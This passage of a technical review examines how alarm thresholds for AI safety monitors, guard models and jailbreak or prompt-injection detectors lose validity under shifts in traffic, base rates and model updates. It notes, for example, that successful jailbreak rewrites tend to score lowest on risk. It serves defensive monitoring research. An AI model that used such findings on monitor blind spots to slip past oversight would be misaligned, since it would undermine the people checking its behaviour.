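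At the 10% budget, by contrast, the monitors raised too many false alarms. The activation monitor flagged 14 of the 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the other two flagged 15 each (20.0%). Bad luck in choosing the cut is unlikely to explain this, because 14 or more false alarms would have had a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The model, code and type of attack were the same in both parts of the data, but the user tasks were different, and that seems to have been enough to raise the harmless scores.

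Alarms were also unevenly spread across apps. At the 5% cut, every case the main monitors caught came from tasks in the Slack messaging app, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack, so a budget set for the whole benchmark does not keep the rate within that budget for each app's users.

In ST-WebAgentBench, browser agents work in a customer-management program. The monitors never raised an alarm there because the benchmark has too few harmless task templates to set a usable threshold. It has 23, while at 95% confidence a 5% false-alarm budget requires 59 and a 10% budget requires 29. In this case, Gao's procedure sets the threshold at infinity. Gao counts the result as an abstention because reporting a false-alarm rate of zero would be accurate but uninformative. At 90% confidence, a 10% budget requires only 22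 harmless templates, so a usable threshold would have existed.

Gao concludes that none of the four settings supports a claim that the alarm works, and that activation monitors do not fail in general. Both conclusions seem right, although the audit can't show how often such monitors work. The settings are not a random sample of monitoring tasks, both agent settings use one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and nobody measured the burden of a review or the harm from a wrongful block.

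### When AUROC falls and detection rises

AUROC summarizes the whole ROC curve, but a monitor with a 5% false-alarm budget can operate only on the leftmost twentieth of it. Suppose one monitor scores 5% of harmless cases above every harmful case and otherwise ranks the cases perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.95, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it catches no harmful cases. A second monitor scores 70% of harmful cases above every harmless case and scatters the other 30% at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is only 0.85, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it catches 71.5% of harmful cases.

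Gao found a milder version of this in real data. Using the LASR requests, Gao retrained the activation monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates between 0 and 10%, instead of over the whole ROC curve. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Someone choosing by AUROC would have kept the original monitor, which was worse at this budget.

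This example shows what can happen but does not establish a general method. Gao had already looked at the test results when trying it. Detection also fell from 71.9% with the original to 57.4% with a version trained for the 5% false-alarm budget. One plausible reason is that a narrower strip contains fewer harmless cases to learn from.

### One cut on a verifier's signal

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests about the simplest possible design. After each step, a separate verifier model scores the output so far for safety or correctness, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. Schirmer and colleagues count false alarms per whole sequence, which avoids the problem of false-alarm rates compounding across steps.

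They set the cut in two ways. The stricter one keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget with a chosen confidence, as Gao's procedure does. The looser one keeps it within the budget on average over the calibration samples a team might have drawn. It uses the rule from *CORA*, but counts false alarms instead of harmful actions let through. Because that rule adds one to both the error count and the sample size, a 5% budget needs only 19 harmless sequences instead of 59. However, any particular cut may well exceed the budget, and with 19 sequences the chance of that is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The 23 templates that were too few for Gao's procedure would have been enough for this rule.

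Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with a more elaborate method that fits a separate statistical model for every step and treats the scores as evidence in a running hypothesis test. On mathematical problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B, the fixed cuts kept false alarms at or below the target, while one version of the elaborate method exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on Mistral's solutions. The versions of the elaborate method caught somewhat more of the wrong solutions, but much later than the fixed cuts, which raised alarms about halfway through. Earlier alarms save computation and expose the user to less of the bad output.

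How much harm a threshold catches depends on the verifier. Detection was close to 100% on a dataset of harmful text for which the verifier had been specially trained. It stayed below 80% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, with the general-purpose filter Llama Guard as verifier. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier for Mistral's maths with the model's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this reduced detection from over 90% to around 50%. A valid threshold keeps false alarms within the budget even when the signal is weak, but it then misses more harm.

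In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on past runs labelled only as successes or failures, then used successful runs to set its alarm threshold with a false-alarm budget of 10% per run. Its average detection rate ranged from 56.1% to 93.0% across four benchmarks. Two simpler methods with the same budget caught 81% to 100% of failures on three of the benchmarks, but their alarms came just before the run ended, too late to save much, so detection rates alone would have made them look better. *Learn then Bet* (2026) builds the false-alarm requirement into the monitor's training. With a small coding agent, its monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens and raised output precision from 18.33% to 21.59%, at a false-alarm rate of 13.64%.

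All of these guarantees assume that the harmless cases used to set the cut are exchangeable with those the monitor scores later. Roughly, this means that someone who shuffled the two sets together could not tell which set a case came from. Schirmer and colleagues took both sets from the same datasets. Gao's 10% cuts on AgentDojo failed when only the user tasks changed.

Raghav's probe shows how a change in permissions could do the same. The probe responds more to an upcoming disclosure than to a broken rule. In new episodes where the agent had just read the secret, 97% to 100% of disclosures scored above the cut, whether or not the operator's rule allowed them. If a team set the cut on agents that never share such values and then let them share some, false alarms would rise sharply.

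The model can change too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small models, froze them, and tested them after routine updates. Quantization, which stores the model's weights in lower-precision number formats, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method.

Model updates reduced detection at a low false-alarm rate more than they reduced AUROC. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median loss over all updates was 0.024 in AUROC and 8.7 points in detection at a 5% false-alarm rate. Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is normally measured with a threshold reset for the new scores, so a threshold left in place could do worse, and its false-alarm rate could drift. Stale probes can often be repaired. In Duan's repair test, realigning the updated model's activations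 with the old ones fixed all 111 stale probes without new labels. The repair doesn't restore the old false-alarm guarantee, though. To certify a 5% budget again, a team would have to run at least 59 harmless tasks on the updated model and set the threshold from their scores.

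## Guard models when the traffic changes

A threshold can go out of date when the inputs change, even if the model stays the same. This is a common problem for guard models, which are classifiers (usually fine-tuned language models) that screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. A typical guard model answers "safe" or "unsafe", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 on its probability of "unsafe". A developer who uses one unchanged applies that threshold to traffic that may be quite different from the model's training data.

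### An audit of nine guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine freely downloadable guard models on public benchmarks. They took the probabilities each model gave its two label words, rescaled them to sum to 1, and compared the model's confidence in its chosen label with the share of chosen labels that were correct. Errors at the two ends of the risk scale can cancel in this version of expected calibration error (ECE), so the ECE of the risk score itself, computed with the same bins, would be at least as large.

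WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 0.144, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 0.114. ECE varied widely between benchmarks. WildGuard's was 0.044 on one set of prompts and 0.338 on another, and the first version of Llama Guard ranged from 0.090 to 0.681. Most of the models were overconfident, often giving their labels more than 90% probability. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 0.349.

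Some newer guard models are better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest guard models tested, and 0.088 for the paper's own LLaDA-Guard. The tests also show that good ranking does not ensure good performance at a threshold of 0.5. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had a higher AUC-PR than LLaDA-Guard (0.898 against 0.845) but a lower F1 (0.689 against 0.776). On a set of chatbot responses, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma had an AUC-PR of 0.909 but an F1 of 0.262, presumably because it scored most unsafe responses below 0.5.

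### When only the base rate changes

Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on 20,000 safe and 20,000 unsafe examples. Suppose that only one message in 1,000 is harmful in the traffic that such a model later screens. The effect on its scores follows from Bayes' rule. Let b be the base rate, f₁(s) the density of score s among harmful cases, and f₀(s) its density among harmless ones. Then

odds of harm at score s = b/(1 − b) · f₁(s)/f₀(s)

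If the base rate changes to b′ but harmful cases still look like the old harmful cases, and harmless cases like the old harmless ones, then f₁ and f₀ stay the same. Only the first factor changes:

new odds = old odds · [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)]

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate at any threshold depend only on f₁ and f₀, so the ROC curve and AUROC do not change.

Take a score of 0.9 that was calibrated on data where half the cases were harmful. Its odds are 9 to 1. With one harmful case in 1,000, the odds shrink by a factor of 999, to 9 in 999, which is a probability of 0.9%. Here are some other scores:

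| Score, calibrated where half the cases are harmful | True risk if 1 in 100 is harmful | True risk if 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 0.50 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.89% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

If a team wants a human to see every case with a true risk above 10%, the threshold is true odds of 1 to 9. On the old scale, that is 999/9 = 111 to 1, or a score of 0.991. If the team sets the threshold at a score of 0.10 instead, it escalates every case with a true risk above about 1 in 9,000, as if one missed harm were as bad as 9,000 reviews instead of 10.

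Suppose the base rate in the first section's example of a thousand actions falls from 5.7% to 0.1%, while harmful and harmless actions are each spread over the four groups as before. Group D's harm rate falls from 80% to 6.2% and group C's from 30% to 0.7%. No group is risky enough to justify a review any more, so the lowest-cost policy is to let every action run, which costs 10 per 1,000 actions. Scorer 1's AUROC is still 0.879, but it also still gives groups D and C scores of 0.80 and 0.30. A cut of 0.10 on its scores therefore sends about 64 actions to review and costs about 67.

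Correcting for the base rate takes one number, b′, and shifts every log-odds by the same amount. LLaDA-Guard suits this correction because its score estimates how much more likely a text is under the label "unsafe" than under "safe". Lek and colleagues turn this score into a probability by assuming that both labels are equally common. A user who knows the true base rate could instead add its log-odds to the score, but Lek and colleagues note that the base rate is often unknown in practice.

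Shifting a guard model's scores by the wrong amount can make its calibration worse than leaving them alone. Liu and colleagues tried contextual calibration, which scores an empty input, treats the result as the model's bias, and divides it out of every other score. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. On two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, this lowered WildGuard's ECE from 0.044 to 0.002 and from 0.063 to 0.001. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, it raised the ECE from 0.338 to 0.587. Liu and colleagues tried three corrections, and none worked for every model and benchmark.

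A team could infer the base rate from the share of traffic its guard model flags, but this works badly when harm is rare. Suppose a guard model catches 80% of harmful messages, raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, and screens traffic in which 0.1% of messages are harmful. It flags 5.08% of messages, and correcting for the expected false alarms and misses gives the right base rate. If the false-alarm rate on this traffic is really 5.2%, the same calculation gives a base rate of 0.37%, almost four times the true rate.

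The base rate also affects ECE. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proves that m attacks with scores near zero can add at most m/N to the ECE of N cases, so their effect on ECE shrinks toward zero as attacks become rarer. One test ran Prompt-Guard-2, Meta's detector for prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads), on 838 documents, 60 of which contained a harmful injection. The detector's ECE over all the documents was 0.062, which looks good, but the average gap between its score and the true label on the 60 attacks was 0.907.

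Biswas describes the detector as miscalibrated on attacks, but the 0.907 is the average distance between an attack's score and 1, and even a perfectly calibrated scorer can do badly on that measure. Scorer 1 gets 0.64 on the 57 harmful actions because some of them look like harmless ones. The 0.907 does mean that the detector gave attacks an average score of 0.09, so it missed most of them at any ordinary threshold, which the ECE of 0.062 did not reveal.

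### When the inputs look different

The base-rate correction assumes that harmful and harmless cases each look as they did before. Several 2026 studies test what happens when they don't.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on a model's activations to recognise malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, but the pooled AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time and tested on it. One likely reason for the drop is that datasets differ in format and style. A classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, so a probe can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack.

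The best single cut for the unseen datasets was 0.01, with an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default of 0.5. Part of the gap between the two cuts comes from using F1 to choose the best one. F1 is twice the number of harmful cases flagged, divided by the number of cases flagged plus the number of harmful cases. Flagging one more case with a harm probability of p adds 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half of F1. The best cut for calibrated scores would therefore have been about 0.42, half of 0.848. A best cut of 0.01 means that the probes scored many malicious prompts from unfamiliar datasets close to zero.

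No single cut suited every dataset. The best cut was 0.01 for two datasets and 0.73 for another. A calibrated score could not have a best cut as high as 0.73, because the cut that maximizes its F1 is half the maximum F1 and so cannot exceed 0.5. Base rates don't explain the spread. One dataset with a best cut of 0.01 is 37% malicious, and the one with a best cut of 0.73 is 50% malicious. Converted to odds, the two base rates differ by a factor of 1.7 and the two cuts by a factor of about 270. The correction also predicts a lower cut for the dataset with the higher base rate, but that dataset had the higher cut. At a cut of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 0.4% on a set of written instructions and 17.4% on company emails.

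Estimates of a guard model's reliability can also be poorly calibrated on new data. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is correct, and tested each one on a dataset left out of its training. Of the 15 combinations, one had both the best ECE, 0.206, and the best AUROC, 0.781. The others had ECEs up to 0.354 and AUROCs down to 0.554. Even the best estimator's probabilities were off by about 20 points on average, so a team that accepted verdicts scored above 0.90 could not assume that at most 10% of them were wrong.

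The ranking was still useful. A team that accepted only the highest-scoring verdicts could have kept 24% to 36% of all verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, although the guard models were wrong on 33% to 44% of all cases. The shares kept are a best case because Faulkner and colleagues calculated them from the test labels.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, measured ranking, calibration and threshold transfer on the same score. The score comes from a classifier that reads a model's attention patterns before it answers and estimates whether the prompt is harmful. Luo and colleagues trained it on one dataset, then froze it and changed the prompts:

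| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE | F1 at the old cut (0.5) | F1 at a re-tuned cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrased | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| Translated and back into English | 0.987 | 0.041 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Translated into Chinese | 0.802 | 0.247 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| Translated into French | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

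Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration and threshold transfer degrade before ranking does. The table supports a weaker claim, that all three got worse together and ranking got worse the least. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the ECE rose eightfold while AUROC fell by 0.135. But an AUROC of 0.850 means that the score puts 15% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 1.5%. A re-tuned cut helped on three of the five changed sets and slightly hurt on the Chinese one. (F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so it is safer to compare the two cuts within a row than to compare rows.)

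The difference in base rate explains most of this score's threshold problem on WildJailbreak. After Luo and colleagues reweighted both the original prompts and WildJailbreak to be half harmful, the threshold chosen on the original prompts had an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, against 0.796 for the best possible threshold. Two other scores still had larger gaps after the same reweighting.

Recalibrating on the original prompts had mixed results. Platt scaling lowered the ECE on those prompts from 0.045 to 0.009 and improved five of the changed sets. But it raised the ECE from 0.041 to 0.171 on the prompts translated back into English, where the score had needed no correction. A team with no labelled cases from its new traffic can't tell whether recalibrating this way has made its scores better or worse.

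Good ranking on familiar data is weak evidence of good ranking on other data. Luo and colleagues tried two simpler classifiers on the same attention patterns as their main classifier. All three had an AUROC near 0.98 on the original prompts, but on the changed sets the simpler two averaged 0.55 and 0.64, while the main classifier averaged 0.75.

### Cuts on real users' prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how jailbreak detectors' false-alarm rates change on real user traffic. They tested five detectors on four chat models. Four of the detectors use a model's internal signals, and the fifth uses how unusual the text is. They set each threshold so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, raised an alarm. They call this calibration, but it is threshold tuning. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts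 from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real conversations.

With a cut set on 200 Dolly prompts for a 5% false-alarm budget, the false-alarm rate of a detector called MTK rose to between 11.6% and 27.2% on ToxicChat, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs of detector and chat model exceeded the budget. With so few prompts, the true rate could reach about 9% by chance, but most of the results were higher. A cut set on equally few ToxicChat prompts had a lower false-alarm rate, so the kind of prompt was the main cause of the excess false alarms. Dolly's prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which put the cut too low.

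Too low a cut also makes a detector look better at catching attacks. These are the results for a simple probe on activations, with detection averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak:

| Chat model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly cut | Detection, Dolly cut | Detection, ToxicChat cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
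| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought false alarms on new ToxicChat prompts back to roughly 5% or less, but lowered detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. The probe's ranking of prompts did not change. A developer who had tested false alarms only on Dolly would have reported 95% detection at a 5% false-alarm rate, which the probe could not achieve on real users' prompts.

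Detection can also change abruptly near the threshold. With Llama 2, MTK ranked one kind of jailbreak well above harmless prompts, with an AUROC of 0.942, but caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. At a false-alarm rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Most of the attacks' scores must lie in a narrow band just below the stricter threshold, so a small change in traffic could make the detector go from catching nearly all of them to catching almost none.

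A threshold carried over from other traffic can also catch too few harmful prompts. Luo and colleagues set a threshold on harmless prompts from their original source and applied it to WildJailbreak, where it caught 3% of the harmful prompts. A threshold set on WildJailbreak's own harmless prompts would have caught 25%.

The threshold can be reset on recent harmless traffic, but someone has to confirm that the traffic is harmless. One way to avoid this is to reuse the old labelled cases and give more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this on four safety classifiers, and for three of them the step that computes the weights failed without any visible error. Compressing each input's representation to 32 numbers beforehand raised coverage, the quantity the method is supposed to guarantee,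 by 33 points for Llama Guard and 20.5 points for ShieldGemma on traffic that had changed over time.

### Ranking lost while confidence holds up

Ranking can also collapse while the scores look almost normal. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text in the model. They then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model, without changing the classifier.

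The AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance, while average confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. A team that monitored only average confidence might not have noticed a problem. 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 80%, and its predictions at 90% confidence were right 56% of the time. The ECE rose from 0.012 to 0.226 at the largest drift.

The classifier multiplies each embedding by a set of weights and adds up the results to get the log-odds of "toxic". Noise adds a random amount to that sum, which often flips its sign, and so the label, but doesn't systematically move it closer to zero. The probabilities therefore stay close to 0 or 1.

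If a score ranks comments no better than chance, neither recalibration nor a new threshold can fix it. The correct probability for every comment is then the base rate, so the recalibrated classifier would behave like scorer 5, which gives every action 0.057.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of a routine update. Sahoo and colleagues describe the drift that broke the classifier as a turn of about one degree, with noise of size 0.02. But their formula adds random noise of that size to each of about 900 coordinates, which makes the noise vector about 0.6 times as long as the embedding and turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees. They also warn that real updates may behave differently. In Duan's tests with real updates, described in the previous section, AUROC fell much less in most cases.

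### A good score for the wrong outcome

We have so far assumed that the label is the right one to predict. A guard model is trained to detect harmful prompts, but its owner may care more about whether the chatbot will comply with them. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score for harmful intent also predicts compliance.

Rewriting 100 harmful requests to get past the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B raised the share that produced a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. It also lowered the score's AUROC for distinguishing harmful and harmless requests from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. Among the 100 rewritten requests, however, the 27 that succeeded usually scored lower than the 73 that failed. The score's AUROC for success was 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), so a successful request scored higher than a failed one only about a fifth of the time.

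A filter built on this score mostly blocked harmful requests that would have failed anyway. With a threshold intended for a 5% false-alarm rate, it blocked 31 of the 73 that would have failed and 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded. This reduced the number of harmful answers from 27 to 23, but 35% of the harmful requests that passed the filter succeeded, compared with 27% without it.

One plausible reason is that the chatbot refuses requests that look harmful, so the ones that succeed tend to be those that look least harmful to it, and these also tend to get the lowest risk scores. Luo and colleagues treat a similar explanation as a hypothesis. The reversal does not occur with every chatbot. With scores computed from each chatbot's own attention patterns, the AUROC for success was 0.078 on Qwen but 0.470, close to chance, on Mistral, which complied with most harmful requests even before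 the rewriting. The Llama result rests on only 27 successes, as labelled by an automated judge. A second automated judge accepted only 14 of them, and the AUROC was again 0.220.

Recalibrating the score on success labels would not make it useful for deciding which requests to block. Because the ranking is reversed, pool adjacent violators, the algorithm from the second section, would merge almost all requests into one group with a score of about 0.27, although that score would be calibrated for success.

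The internal signals did contain this information, however. When Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same signals, with success as the label, its AUROC for success was 0.930 on unseen requests, 0.875 on a style of rewriting left out of training, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak. Training such a classifier requires running the chatbot on harmful requests and labeling its answers, and the labels apply only to that chatbot. The same 100 requests succeeded 27% of the time on Llama, 70% on Mistral and 10% on Qwen. Scores perfectly calibrated for success on Llama would therefore have an ECE of at least 0.43 on Mistral.
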